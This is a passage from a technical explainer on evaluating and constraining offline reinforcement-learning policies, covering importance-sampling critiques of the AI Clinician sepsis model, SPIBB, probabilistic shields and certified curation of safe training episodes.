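The 2018 estimate used weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. This keeps the estimate within the range of actual outcomes but adds some bias. It also hides how few patients contribute to the estimate, which can be measured by the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². If one patient has a weight of 1,000 and 999 others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 4, and that one patient's outcome gets half the total weight.

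The AI policy recommends a single action in each state, so a patient's weight would normally fall to zero if the clinicians departed from it once. Komorowski and colleagues avoided this by testing a softened version that takes the recommended action 99% of the time. If the other 24 actions share the remaining 1% equally, each has a probability of about 0.0004. One departure then divides the weight by roughly 2,400. Every patient stays in the formula, but most have almost no influence.

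Doctors' fluid doses were close to the recommendation about 36% of the time. If each of 14 steps matched independently at that rate, fewer than one in a million patients would match throughout. The true proportion is higher because matches cluster, since a stable patient may need the same treatment all day. The patients who match throughout may therefore be more stable than the rest.

Gottesman and colleagues, who include three members of the AI Clinician team, tested this kind of evaluation on 19,275 patients from the same Boston database. They call the standard importance-sampling estimators unreliable for the sepsis problem, because histories contain up to 20 decisions and only one outcome. Over 50 random divisions of the data, the unweighted estimates varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range of −100 to 100. The weighted estimates were more plausible but too uncertain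 to clearly rank the learned policy, random treatment and no treatment. One estimator that relied partly on a model favoured the learned policy over the doctors, but this possible advantage disappeared without the model.

They also found that the recommendations depended on arbitrary choices. When they grouped patients into 100 states and repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed on only 26% of treatments. With 200 states, agreement with the original policy was 14%.

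Komorowski and colleagues built 500 models from different clusterings and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound. Choosing the maximum again favours estimates that are too optimistic. Testing the chosen model on other hospitals' records removes this bias but does not increase the number of patients whose treatment matched the policy.

### Causes missing from the record

Even with a large effective sample, an estimate can be wrong if doctors acted on something the record omits. Suppose half the patients in one recorded state look sicker to the doctor in a way that no variable captures. The doctor gives these patients a high dose and 40% die, though 50% would have died on a low dose. The other half receive a low dose and 10% die.

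A policy that always gives the low dose has an estimated death rate of 10%, because the recorded patients who received that dose have a weight of 2 and the others have a weight of 0. Its true death rate would be 30%, worse than the doctors' 25%. This decision has only one step and half the patients count toward the estimate, so more data would only make the wrong answer look more certain. The random settings in the insulin log prevented this error because they could not depend on how the patient felt.

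Gottesman and colleagues observed a related failure in which their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. These patients usually receive aggressive treatment and often die anyway, so the algorithm's estimates favored rarely tried alternatives. They point out that no statistical test can establish whether the record contains all the relevant causes, and recommend asking clinicians whether the chosen variables are sufficient.

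The same problem weakens the finding that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the system's recommendations. A patient who needs no vasopressor matches perfectly if the system recommends none. Large mismatches arise mostly among patients ill enough to need a large dose. Mortality could therefore rise with the mismatch even if the recommendations had no value.

### The authors' reply

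In 2019, Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician, partly because a policy of giving neither fluids nor vasopressors often scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the no-treatment policy's score is based only on patients who received neither treatment, and these patients were the healthiest. They argued that the AI policy does not benefit from the same effect, because it gives more vasopressors than the doctors do.

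The argument rules out the simplest version of the bias, in which the system scores well by recommending no treatment. But even on this argument, a policy can score well because of the kind of patients whose treatment matched it. A policy that gives more vasopressors could still match the treatment of healthier patients within each recorded state.

The reply also reports that in simulations based on the learned transition probabilities, the doctors' policy produced a death rate of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. This shows that the model reproduces the doctors' results, for which there is abundant data, but not how accurate it is for other treatments.

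The second is that, in 513 of the 750 states, doctors chose the recommended action more than 5% of the time. Komorowski and colleagues cite this to show that the system does not recommend treatments that doctors almost never use. However, a 5% share is much less useful for testing a whole course of treatment. If doctors choose an action 5% of the time and the new policy almost always chooses it, the ratio of the two probabilities is nearly 20. Over two such steps, the ratios multiply to nearly 400, and over five, to about three million.

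Komorowski and colleagues accept that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and that their estimates and confidence intervals may be biased. They describe the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and say it needs prospective testing first.

### Staying close to current practice

A hospital that cannot run a trial can make the test easier by changing less. Thomas and colleagues allow for this in their 2015 algorithm by mixing the new policy with the old one:

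mixed policy = α × new policy + (1 − α) × old policy.

The method chooses α by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the data and checking on the rest. In the example with 20 junctions, α = 0.1 means that the cart turns left 55% of the time instead of 50%. The ratios become 1.1 and 0.9, so no trip's weight can exceed 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. If every trip costs 5, about 2,300 test trips are enough to approve the mixture, compared with 3.1 billion for the full change.

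The cautious version also brings only a small part of any benefit. Using it produces new records with more left turns, which can support a larger step later, but a learner whose log is final can't add those records and is limited to the first step. The next section covers methods that build caution into training by falling back to recorded behaviour where data are scarce.

For sepsis, a hospital could test a change to one decision, such as when to start vasopressors, and leave the rest of the treatment to the doctors. This keeps most ratios at 1. A policy that chooses both doses every four hours for three days has up to 18 ratios that can differ from 1. Shorter intervals would let a policy react sooner but add more ratios, so the interval affects which policies a hospital can test. Komorowski and colleagues call four hours "quite coarse", and *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning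 for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) examines the choice of interval.

Doctors would also follow only some of the advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of clinicians that uses the AI Clinician, points out that recommendations have an effect only if clinicians implement them. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) also examines how such advice affects doctors' choices. If doctors reject recommendations at random, the resulting policy is a mixture like the one above, which is easier to test. But doctors presumably reject advice for reasons, some of which are missing from the record, so the resulting policy is neither their old practice nor the one tested on the log.

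A prospective trial would avoid these problems by assigning the advice at random and comparing survival. If the claimed benefits are real, the trial might not need to be large. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* cites an estimate that sepsis treatment models could reduce mortality from about 13% to about 5%. A trial with 200 patients in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A reduction from 13% to 12% could also save many lives, but detecting it as reliably would require about 17,000 patients per group.

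### What a passed test measures

Even a trial measures only the outcome someone chose to record. In the main insulin experiment, the algorithm satisfied its constraint on low blood sugar in every trial, but its new settings often increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar. When Thomas and colleagues changed the constraint to forbid such an increase, the algorithm returned no new settings in any of the 32 trials. They confirmed that this was correct because each of the 27 candidates either increased high blood sugar or lowered the expected return. Both experiments used the same patient and candidates, so whether the new settings counted as safe depended entirely on the definition of harm.

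The definition also affects how much data the test needs. The algorithm needed more data with a constraint on the share of the day spent at or below 70 mg/dL than with the original measure. The original measure also counts smaller drops, so more days provide information about it.

For sepsis, Jeter and colleagues suggested paying more attention to short-term goals such as blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments can improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels and still reduce long-term survival, and that survival at 90 days matters more to patients. But the test records included deaths only if they happened in hospital. In the Boston data, 11.3% of patients died in hospital and 18.9% within 90 days, so about two-fifths of the deaths by day 90 happened after discharge. If the proportion was similar in the other hospitals, many of the patients counted as survivors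 in the test died within 90 days.

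## Restricting actions with a model built from the dataset

Mixing a new policy with the old one applies the same caution to every decision, even where the log holds thousands of relevant records. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) applies caution only where records are scarce. It does this during training, so it does not depend on a statistical test of the finished policy. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a shield, a filter computed from the same log that forbids actions with too high a risk of leading to an unsafe state.

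### Copying the baseline where records are scarce

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents SPIBB, a method for a learner that knows the behaviour policy, called the baseline. If an action was recorded in a state fewer than a threshold of N∧ times, it keeps its baseline probability in that state. The remaining probability all goes to the action with the highest estimated return among those that meet the threshold.

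Suppose the warehouse cart passed a junction 1,000 times. The drivers turned left 600 times, went straight 390 times and turned right 10 times. With N∧ = 20, the new policy still turns right 1% of the time, however good or bad those ten trips look. If going straight has a higher estimated return than turning left, the policy goes straight the other 99% of the time.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy satisfies

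J(π) ≥ J(baseline) − ζ,

so the improvement is only approximate, and the policy may be worse than the baseline by up to ζ. This allowance can be enormous. For a grid with 25 states, four actions, returns of at most 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the main term of ζ is about 128 at N∧ = 20. To bring the loss down to 0.1 without copying the baseline, a learner would need about 8 million records of every state-action pair.

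The practical case for SPIBB therefore comes from experiments. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets on such a grid. Ordinary learning sometimes produced disastrous policies even from large datasets, because it relied on actions that appeared only once or twice in the data. With N∧ = 20, SPIBB did no worse than the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs.

None of this sets an absolute level of safety. If the drivers' policy has an expected cost of 40, a new policy with the same cost and return meets the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only return, so a cart that delivers more boxes and hits more shelves would count as an improvement. In the example above, if right turns end in collisions, the SPIBB policy still makes them 1% of the time. Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that may lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. It usually did better in their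 experiments, but the proof does not cover it.

### Building the shield

The shield of Galesloot and colleagues takes four steps:

1. Count how often each action in each state led to each next state, and estimate the transition probabilities from the counts.
2. Put an interval around each estimate. The result is an interval MDP, a model that gives a range for every transition probability.
3. For each state and action, compute the chance of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state, using the least favourable probabilities within the intervals.
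4. Forbid the action unless this worst-case chance is above 1 − θ, where θ is the permitted risk.

For a state-action pair with N records, the interval extends on each side of the estimate by

√( log(2/δ_T) / (2N) ),

where δ_T is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true probability. At δ_T = 0.001, this half-width is about 0.195 for 100 records and 0.0195 for 10,000. All the intervals have to be right at once, so Galesloot and colleagues divide a total error probability of 0.1 by the number of possible transitions. The division costs little. With 800 transitions, the half-width at 100 records is still only 0.22. They centre the intervals on smoothed frequencies, although the formula holds for raw ones, so with few records the stated confidence is only approximate.

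The third step works backwards from the end of the trip. Let V(s) be the worst-case chance of success from state s, with V = 1 in a target state and V = 0 in an unsafe one. For every other state,

Q(s, a) = min Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) and V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a),

where the minimum runs over all probabilities P that fit the intervals and add up to one.

In this example, a turn takes the cart onwards in 98% of the records and into a shelf in 2%. The table shows the worst-case chance of reaching the loading bay from one turn away and from five turns away, with δ_T = 0.001.

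| Records of each turn | Half-width | One turn | Five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.195 | 0.785 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.918 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.0195 | 0.961 | 0.82 |
| Exact probabilities known | 0 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

At θ = 0.2, an action needs a chance above 0.8 to be allowed. A single turn passes with 1,000 records, but a route of five turns needs about 6,800 records for each turn, because the allowances for uncertainty multiply.

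Galesloot and colleagues then apply the shield to SPIBB. They set the baseline's probability for each forbidden action to zero and divide the removed probability equally among the permitted actions. SPIBB must copy the corrected baseline's probabilities for forbidden actions as well as rare ones. If the shield forbids the right turn in the earlier example, the probability of that turn falls from 1% to zero.

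### What someone must know beforehand

The user has to supply a list of unsafe states, a list of target states and a map of which transitions are possible, because the log provides only the probabilities.

The map matters because an event that never appears in the log could be either impossible or just rare. If the map includes a turn that ends against the shelf, the shield allows for that outcome even when the log contains no such collision. Any transition missing from the map has a probability of exactly zero, and no amount of data will correct it.

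The choice of targets also determines what the shield protects. In one benchmark, a boat should stay as close as possible to a waterfall without going over, and the target is the edge. Reaching the edge satisfies the specification, so a later fall does not violate it, even though falls are most likely there.

### Ignoring the risks already taken

The theorem states that, with probability at least 90% at the chosen settings, every permitted action leaves a true chance of success of at least 1 − θ, provided the cart takes the safest action at every later step. The learned policy instead maximises reward among the permitted actions, and it may take a small risk repeatedly.

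*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a 10% limit on the chance of reaching a bad state within four steps. A policy meets the limit if it takes the risky action at most once. But a shield that ignores past risk permits the action at every step, because the agent could always behave safely from then on. If the action has a 10% risk each time, taking it four times has a 34% risk. Galesloot and colleagues accept this weakness to keep the computation manageable.

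Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can both bound the total risk and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a coin toss sends the cart to the north or the south hall, each hall has a fast route that always ends in a collision, and the limit on total risk is 50%. A policy may take the fast route in one hall but not in both. When the cart is in the north hall, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the south hall, so it has to block some safe policies to keep the total risk within the limit.

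*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by requiring the agent to declare how it divides a risk budget among the possible next states. In the two-hall example, the agent could assign a budget of 1 to the north and 0 to the south, which averages 0.5. In the four-step example, the first risky action uses up the whole budget of 0.1, and the agent must then avoid all risk. The shield also works with probability ranges learned from samples, and it bounds the total risk from the start of the episode. However, the policy has to keep track of its remaining budget.

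### When no action passes

The theorem also assumes that every state has at least one permitted action. If a state has none, strictly speaking no shield exists, and Koenighofer and colleagues suggest lowering the safety requirement. Galesloot and colleagues permit the safest action and any other whose worst-case chance of staying safe is within a margin κ of the safest action's. With θ = 0.2 and κ = 0.05, if the best action in a state has a chance of 0.30, they would permit every action with a chance of at least 0.25, although the threshold is 0.8.

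The guarantee no longer applies at that point, but the method still returns a policy. A user who would rather have no policy in that case can use the same computation to reject any policy that might reach a state with no action above the threshold.

When the log is small, this fallback is probably the normal case. In a benchmark with 800 transitions, SPIBB starts to optimise over an action once the log has four records of that action. With four records, the interval's half-width is 1.1, so the interval rules out nothing, and the action fails the threshold unless all of its possible outcomes are harmless.

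Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recorded how often a similar shield used the fallback. Their method runs online and recomputes the shield as new data arrive, which is impossible with a fixed log. Before any data arrived, every action looked unsafe, so the shield mostly used the fallback. Intervals of the kind described above sometimes stayed too wide even after training. In an aircraft task, a shield using narrower intervals without a statistical guarantee still used the fallback most of the time. With θ = 0.05, its final policies had a violation in 8.3% of episodes.

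### Why the states must be few

The shield needs separate counts for every state and action, so it suits problems with a small number of recurring states rather than continuous tasks. Methods that learn a feasible region with a neural network, such as FISOR, can generalise across similar states, but they cannot attach an interval to each transition.

The list of states also grows quickly when several objects move. The largest benchmark, a version of Pacman on a 7 × 7 grid with two ghosts, has 49³ = 117,649 states. A third ghost would raise that to 5.8 million. Koenighofer and colleagues report that shields can handle billions of states, but those shields start from a known model, whereas here each state-action pair needs its own data. If each ghost has up to four moves, shrinking the half-width to 0.01, which is also the permitted risk in Pacman, takes about 94,000 records of one pair. With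 fewer records, any action that might run straight into a ghost fails the check, even if it never hit one in the log.

### Results on four benchmarks

Galesloot and colleagues compared SPIBB with and without the shield on four tasks, all with γ = 0.95.

| Benchmark | Task | States | Permitted risk θ | N∧ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | Reach a goal and avoid five traps | 50 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Wet Chicken | Keep a boat near a waterfall | 26 | 0.2 | 7 |
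| Frozen Lake | Cross slippery ice with holes | 64 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Pacman | Cross a maze with two ghosts | 117,649 | 0.01 | 3 |

They repeated each experiment 1,000 times and reported the average return and the average of the ten worst runs. They also tested DUIPI, a method that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each estimated return. They present the results only as curves plotted against dataset size, measured in steps for Wet Chicken and in episodes for the other tasks.

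The shielded methods had higher average returns than the unshielded ones with small datasets, and generally similar returns with large ones. The gain was usually larger in the worst runs. In Pacman, the ten worst shielded runs had a higher average return than all the unshielded runs at every dataset size.

On Frozen Lake, the shielded methods learned from small datasets to avoid the holes but not to reach the goal, and their return was just above zero. The unshielded policies also failed to reach the goal, and they took unsafe actions.

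The shielded methods started with a map of possible transitions, which SPIBB does not use. This advantage, together with the fallback's ranking of actions, may explain much of the gain on small datasets, where the theorem's assumption is least likely to hold. Galesloot and colleagues do not report how often their shield used the fallback. For Wet Chicken, they give κ as 0.05 in one place and 0.5 in another, and the larger value would permit much riskier actions.

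The experiments measure safety only through the return. Unsafe states have negative rewards and all others have rewards of zero or more, so a negative return shows that a policy sometimes enters an unsafe state. On Random MDPs, the shielded return started slightly below zero, so some of those policies entered traps. But a policy can also enter unsafe states and still have a positive return. For example, a policy that reaches a goal worth 1 in 80% of episodes and falls into a hole worth −1 in the rest has an undiscounted return of 0.6. Comparing the policies with θ would require their violation rates.

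More data also weakened the shield in some benchmarks. As the intervals narrowed, more actions passed the fixed threshold, and the shielded baseline's return fell. Galesloot and colleagues had chosen thresholds that worked well for small datasets and kept them for large ones.

### A dangerous state on the safe list

The intervals account for uncertainty from having too few records, but not for errors in the list of unsafe states. Suppose the log contains 10,000 examples of a turn. In 6,800 the cart reaches the bay cleanly, in 3,000 it scrapes a shelf with its rear and then reaches the bay, and in 200 it hits a shelf head-on. The true chance of a safe arrival is 0.68, so at θ = 0.2 the shield should forbid the turn.

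| State after a rear scrape | Worst case, 100 records | Worst case, 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Marked unsafe | 0.485 | 0.661 |
| Marked safe | 0.785 | 0.961 |

If the list marks the scrape as safe, the shield blocks the turn with 100 records only because the interval is wide. With enough data, the interval narrows and the shield permits the turn. The transition counts are correct, the true probabilities lie within their intervals, and the theorem holds, but its definition of safety leaves out the scrapes.

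If someone later discovers the mistake, they can move the state to the unsafe list and recompute the shield from the same log. This works only if the log records the scrape as a separate state. A cart without a rear sensor would record all 9,800 arrivals as the same event, and changing the list could not separate them.

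## Certifying the training data with 200 labels

A shield needs a short list of recurring states and someone who knows which are unsafe. For many logs, neither is available, but a person who watches a recorded episode may still be able to tell whether it went over budget. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) relies on such judgements. The method selects recorded episodes that look safe, tests the selection on 200 random labels and then trains a policy to imitate it. If the selection passes, the user gets a certified upper bound on the share of unsafe episodes in the training data.

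### Scoring whole episodes

The method counts an episode as unsafe if its total cost exceeds the budget b. The labeller picks the safer clip in each of 1,000 pairs of 30-step clips, and also marks 200 episodes, drawn at random from the log, as safe or unsafe.

A network learns from the comparisons to give every state a value V(s). Training fits the formula

P(clip A is safer than clip B) = 1 / (1 + exp(Σ_B V(s) − Σ_A V(s))),

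so if the values in clip A add up to 2 more than those in clip B, the network gives A an 88% chance of being the safer one. An episode's score is the average value of its states. This average is more reliable than any single value, because training constrains only the sums over clips. Two networks can disagree about many individual states and still agree about every clip.

Comparisons can rank episodes but, as with OSIL, they do not show where the budget falls in the ranking, so Haroon and Fleming use the 200 labels to locate it. When they set the cut-off from extra comparisons instead, the cloned policy met the budget on only four of fifteen tasks. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* also sorts whole episodes into desirable and undesirable, but Haroon and Fleming know of no earlier method that certifies the make-up of a training set.

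### Testing a cut-off

The user chooses α, the largest acceptable share of unsafe episodes in the selection, and δ, the accepted chance of a false certificate. With Haroon and Fleming's settings of α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, the guarantee is

Pr( the procedure certifies a selection, and more than 25% of it is unsafe ) ≤ 10%.

The probability is over the random draw of the 200 episodes. The guarantee holds no matter how bad the scores are, because bad scores only make certificates rarer.

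The first cut-off keeps the 15% of episodes with the best scores, so about 30 of the 200 labelled episodes fall in the selection. Suppose exactly 30 do. If a quarter of the selection were unsafe, the chance of finding four or fewer unsafe episodes among the 30 would be 9.8%, and the chance of five or fewer would be 20.3%. The test can therefore accept at most four. (These figures use the binomial distribution. Haroon and Fleming use the hypergeometric distribution, which is exact for draws from a finite log.)

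| True share of unsafe episodes in the selection | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 5% | 98% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 15% | 52% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 30% | 3% |

A selection that is 20% unsafe satisfies the limit but fails the test about three times out of four.

If the first selection passes, the procedure tries the best 20% of episodes, then the best 25%, and so on up to 70%. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last selection that passed. This scheme comes from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), a general method for choosing a model's settings with a statistical guarantee.

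Testing twelve cut-offs would normally give twelve chances of error, but this procedure can return a bad selection only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which has a probability of at most 10%. This bound holds only if the user fixes the order before seeing the labels. The usual correction would divide the 10% among the twelve cut-offs, and a selection with 30 labels could then pass only if at most one of the labeled episodes were unsafe.

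### When the procedure must refuse

If the first selection fails, the procedure issues no certificate. If every selection on the list is more than 25% unsafe, any certificate would be false, so the guarantee limits the chance of issuing one to 10%. More labels do not help in that case, because the score cannot isolate a clean enough set of episodes.

If less than 25% of the first selection is unsafe, enough labels will certify it. The number needed depends on how far the unsafe share is below that limit. For an even chance of certification, Haroon and Fleming needed about 140 labels where the margin was 12.7 percentage points, 501 where it was 6.1 and 1,064 where it was 3.7.

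With 200 labels, the procedure also cannot certify a much stricter limit. At α = 0.05, a selection that is 5% unsafe would produce 30 safe labels out of 30 about 21% of the time, so even that result is not enough evidence to certify. At α = 0.10, certification would require all 30 labels to be safe. In the experiments, the procedure never certified at α = 0.05 and almost never at α = 0.10.

If the procedure refuses to certify a selection, it still returns a policy. It estimates a lower limit on the share of safe episodes in the whole log, keeps that fraction of the log by taking the best-scoring episodes, marks the selection as uncertified and clones it. For example, if 60 of the 200 labelled episodes are safe, it keeps about 26% of the log. A user who wants only a certified policy has to stop at the refusal.

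A certificate is weak evidence if the procedure rarely issues one. As in the policy tests for insulin dosing, δ limits the chance that the procedure issues a false certificate, but not the share of certificates that are false. Haroon and Fleming drew 200 labels 2,000 times for each trained score. On PointGoal1, where a small robot drives to a goal, 65% of draws led to a certificate, and 7% of those certificates were false. On PointGoal2, which is harder, only 5% of draws led to a certificate, and all of those certificates were false.

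They therefore recommend estimating the rate of certification from the same labels. Dividing δ by this rate gives an upper limit on the chance that a certificate is false. For example, if δ is 10% and the rate is 50%, the limit is 20%. The limit held in all 24 cases where the true rate was at least 10%. At lower rates it could fail, because the rate estimated from the labels was too high.

### Results on fifteen tasks

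Haroon and Fleming tested the method on fifteen DSRL tasks, using the same settings for all of them. Five tasks have a speed limit and a cost budget of 20, and ten are navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25. The table shows the number of tasks on which the average cost over several trained policies was within the budget.

| Method | Safety information used | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|
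| Cloning the whole log | None | 2 of 15 |
| BC-Safe | A yes/no label for every episode | 12 |
| BC-Safe-Seg | A yes/no label for every segment | 2 |
| CDT | The cost of every step | 5 |
| CPQ | The cost of every step | 4 |
| COptiDICE | The cost of every step | 2 |
| Contrastive preference learning | 1,000 comparisons | 4 |
| Classifier trained on the labels | 200 yes/no labels | 11 |
| Certified safety curation | 1,000 comparisons and 200 yes/no labels | 12 |

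CDT, CPQ and COptiDICE, the three penalty and imitation methods from the DSRL comparison, had far more information and met the budget less often. Haroon and Fleming also tried giving CDT target costs as low as a fifth of the budget. With the best target for each task, CDT met the budget on seven tasks. On the eight tasks where a robot drives to a goal or presses buttons, it exceeded the budget at every target, and on one of the button tasks its cost stayed near 100 throughout.

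The procedure issued certificates on only four of the fifteen tasks: PointGoal1, a similar task with a car (CarGoal1), and two speed-limit tasks (HalfCheetah and Walker2d). On the other eight tasks within budget, the policy came from an uncertified selection. Even getting four was lucky, because the certification rates that Haroon and Fleming measured for each task add up to an average of about two certificates per new set of draws.

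Certificates are rarer than safe policies partly because the labels record only whether an episode exceeds the budget, not by how much. With a budget of 25, episodes with costs of 26 and 500 are both labeled unsafe. A selection full of episodes slightly over budget therefore fails the test, but a policy cloned from it may still meet the budget on average.

The policies also earned less reward than CDT on each of the five tasks where CDT met the budget, for example 2,124 against 2,756 on HalfCheetah. On one button task, the curated policy's reward was slightly below zero.

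Some policies can also be unsafe even when the average cost is within the budget. On PointCircle1, where a robot drives in a circle, the five policies had an average cost of 21 over 2,000 episodes each. Three had costs between 5 and 7, while the other two were over the budget of 25, at 28 and 59.

With the same settings, the method also met a budget of 10 on all five Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks that Haroon and Fleming tried, and it issued certificates on two. On one of these, where a drone has to fly forward, the policy had zero cost but a reward of only 42, compared with 383 for a policy cloned from the whole log. The procedure does not check whether a policy is safe because it does very little.

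### Training CDT on certified data

The certificate describes a set of episodes, so any offline method can train on them. Haroon and Fleming retrained CDT on the certified selections.

| Task | Whole log: reward / cost | Certified selection: reward / cost | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,756 / 5 | 2,048 / 1 | 20 |
| Walker2d | 2,712 / 1 | 2,686 / 3 | 20 |
| CarGoal1 | 26.1 / 36.9 | 7.5 / 6.8 | 25 |
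| PointGoal1 | 20.2 / 36.8 | 5.2 / 5.4 | 25 |

Training on the selections brought CDT within budget on both navigation tasks, but it lost more than 70% of its reward and earned less than a policy that simply cloned the same episodes. On the other two tasks, CDT was already within budget. Haroon and Fleming repeated the experiment with three selections per task and three training runs on each selection, and all 36 runs met the budget. Three of these selections had false certificates, since between just over 25% and about 34% of their episodes were unsafe.

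With α relaxed to 0.40, CDT met the budget on only 14 of 24 selections, while cloning did so on 22. Cloning averages over the recorded actions, so a minority of unsafe episodes has limited influence. CDT is designed to reproduce a high return, and in these logs high-return episodes are often unsafe. The tolerable share of unsafe episodes therefore depends on the learner trained on the data.

### Why selecting whole episodes works better

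The usual alternative to selecting episodes is to keep the whole log and give more weight to steps that look safe. Haroon and Fleming prove that this can fail even when the weights reflect the true cost of every step.

Their example also applies to the warehouse cart. Suppose each trip passes 20 blind corners, and driving through one without braking has a cost of 1. One driver, who made a fifth of the recorded trips, always brakes. The others brake 70% of the time. Together, the drivers braked at 76% of corners, so a policy cloned from the log has a 76% chance of braking at each corner and gets through all 20 safely on only 0.4% of trips.

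Giving every braking step 20 times the weight of the others raises the probability of braking to 98.4% per corner, which makes a whole trip safe 73% of the time. Longer trips are less likely to be safe, and over 1,000 steps, a common episode length in DSRL, the chance falls below one in a million. Keeping it at 90% over 1,000 steps would require giving braking steps about 3,000 times the weight of the others.

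Selecting the trips with no cost solves the problem for trips of any length. These trips contain only braking, so a policy cloned from them always brakes. The safe behaviour in the log came from one driver who braked consistently, and reweighting single steps mixes that driver's actions with everyone else's.

The example assumes that someone can identify the safe trips. The score V(s) could not identify them here, because every trip passes through the same corners and V does not depend on actions. It works on the DSRL tasks because dangerous behaviour is usually visible in the state, as a high speed or a short distance to an obstacle.

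In experiments on nine of the fifteen tasks, reweighting by the true cost of each step met the budget on only two. Reweighting by the learned score met it on seven, and selecting whole episodes met it on eight. But single-step weights often made the policy nearly useless. Reward on HalfCheetah fell to 544, compared with 2,124 for selection, and reward on Hopper, another speed-limit task, was 76, compared with 998.

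The learned score probably did better than the true cost for the same reason as RCI's redistributed costs: it already drops as the robot approaches a violation.

Selecting safe segments, as BC-Safe-Seg does, has a similar weakness to reweighting. A segment in which the cart speeds towards a shelf counts as safe if it ends before the collision, but cloning it teaches the policy to speed.

### A clean selection with an unsafe clone

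The certificate gives no direct information about the policy's cost. On Swimmer, a speed-limit task, the procedure did not issue a certificate, but its fallback selection was 14.5% unsafe, well within the 25% limit. The cloned policies still had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. Even BC-Safe, which trained on Swimmer data with no unsafe episodes, had an average cost of 36.8.

One gap is that the yes/no labels don't record how far an unsafe episode exceeds the budget. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps with a cost of at most 1 per step and b = 20. A selection that is 25% unsafe could have an average cost of up to 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 1,000 = 265, so even a perfect copy of its behaviour could exceed the budget many times over. Haroon and Fleming also tried certifying the selection's average cost, which requires numerical labels, but they obtained certificates on only one task, and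 in at most 8% of draws.

The other gap is imitation error, which builds up as the clone drifts from the recorded states. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that in continuous control this error can grow exponentially with episode length, even when the system is stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that the problem appears milder when states and actions are discrete. The robots in DSRL have continuous actions.

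Broader expert data can prevent this growth, according to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, but strict selection tends to make data narrower. Swimmer seems to illustrate this conflict, since its average cost fell from 58.9 to 14.6 when Haroon and Fleming kept a larger share of the episodes. On Hopper, though, the larger selection let in more unsafe episodes and raised the cost from 3 to 33.

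They give a bound that connects the two gaps:

J_c(π) ≤ J_c(behaviour in the selection) + 2T² c_max ε,

where T is the episode length, c_max the highest cost of a step and ε the average difference between the clone's actions and the recorded ones. With T = 1,000, c_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, the last term is 20,000, although no episode can cost more than 1,000. To keep it below 5, ε would have to be under 0.0000025.

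Running the finished policy gives much stronger evidence. With 2,000 new episodes for each trained policy, Haroon and Fleming could certify that the expected cost was within budget on ten of the fifteen tasks. But this is only possible for users who can run new trials.

### Errors in the 200 labels

All labels in these experiments came from the benchmark's cost function. Haroon and Fleming added noise only to the comparisons. When they reversed up to 30% of the comparisons, the scores became less accurate, but the rate of false certificates stayed within the permitted 10%. The 200 labels used in the test were always correct, so the results do not show what happens when some of them are wrong.

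The effect can be calculated. Let TPR be the share of unsafe episodes that the labeller marks as unsafe, and FPR the share of safe episodes that the labeller marks as unsafe by mistake. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, study the same problem for safety tests of language models, in which another language model acts as the judge. They show that a true limit of α corresponds to a limit on the labels of

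α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) α.

A cart that lacks a rear sensor and misses half its unsafe trips has TPR = 0.5 and FPR = 0. A selection that is 25% unsafe then appears 12.5% unsafe. The test still allows four unsafe labels out of 30, so it passes this selection 68% of the time instead of 10%. Even a selection that is 40% unsafe passes about a quarter of the time. A valid test would use α′ = 0.125 and allow only one unsafe label.

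False alarms make a selection look less safe than it is, so it passes less often, but the guarantee still holds. If the labeller marks 10% of safe episodes as unsafe but misses no unsafe ones, a selection that is truly 10% unsafe appears to be 19% unsafe and passes 30% of the time instead of 82%.

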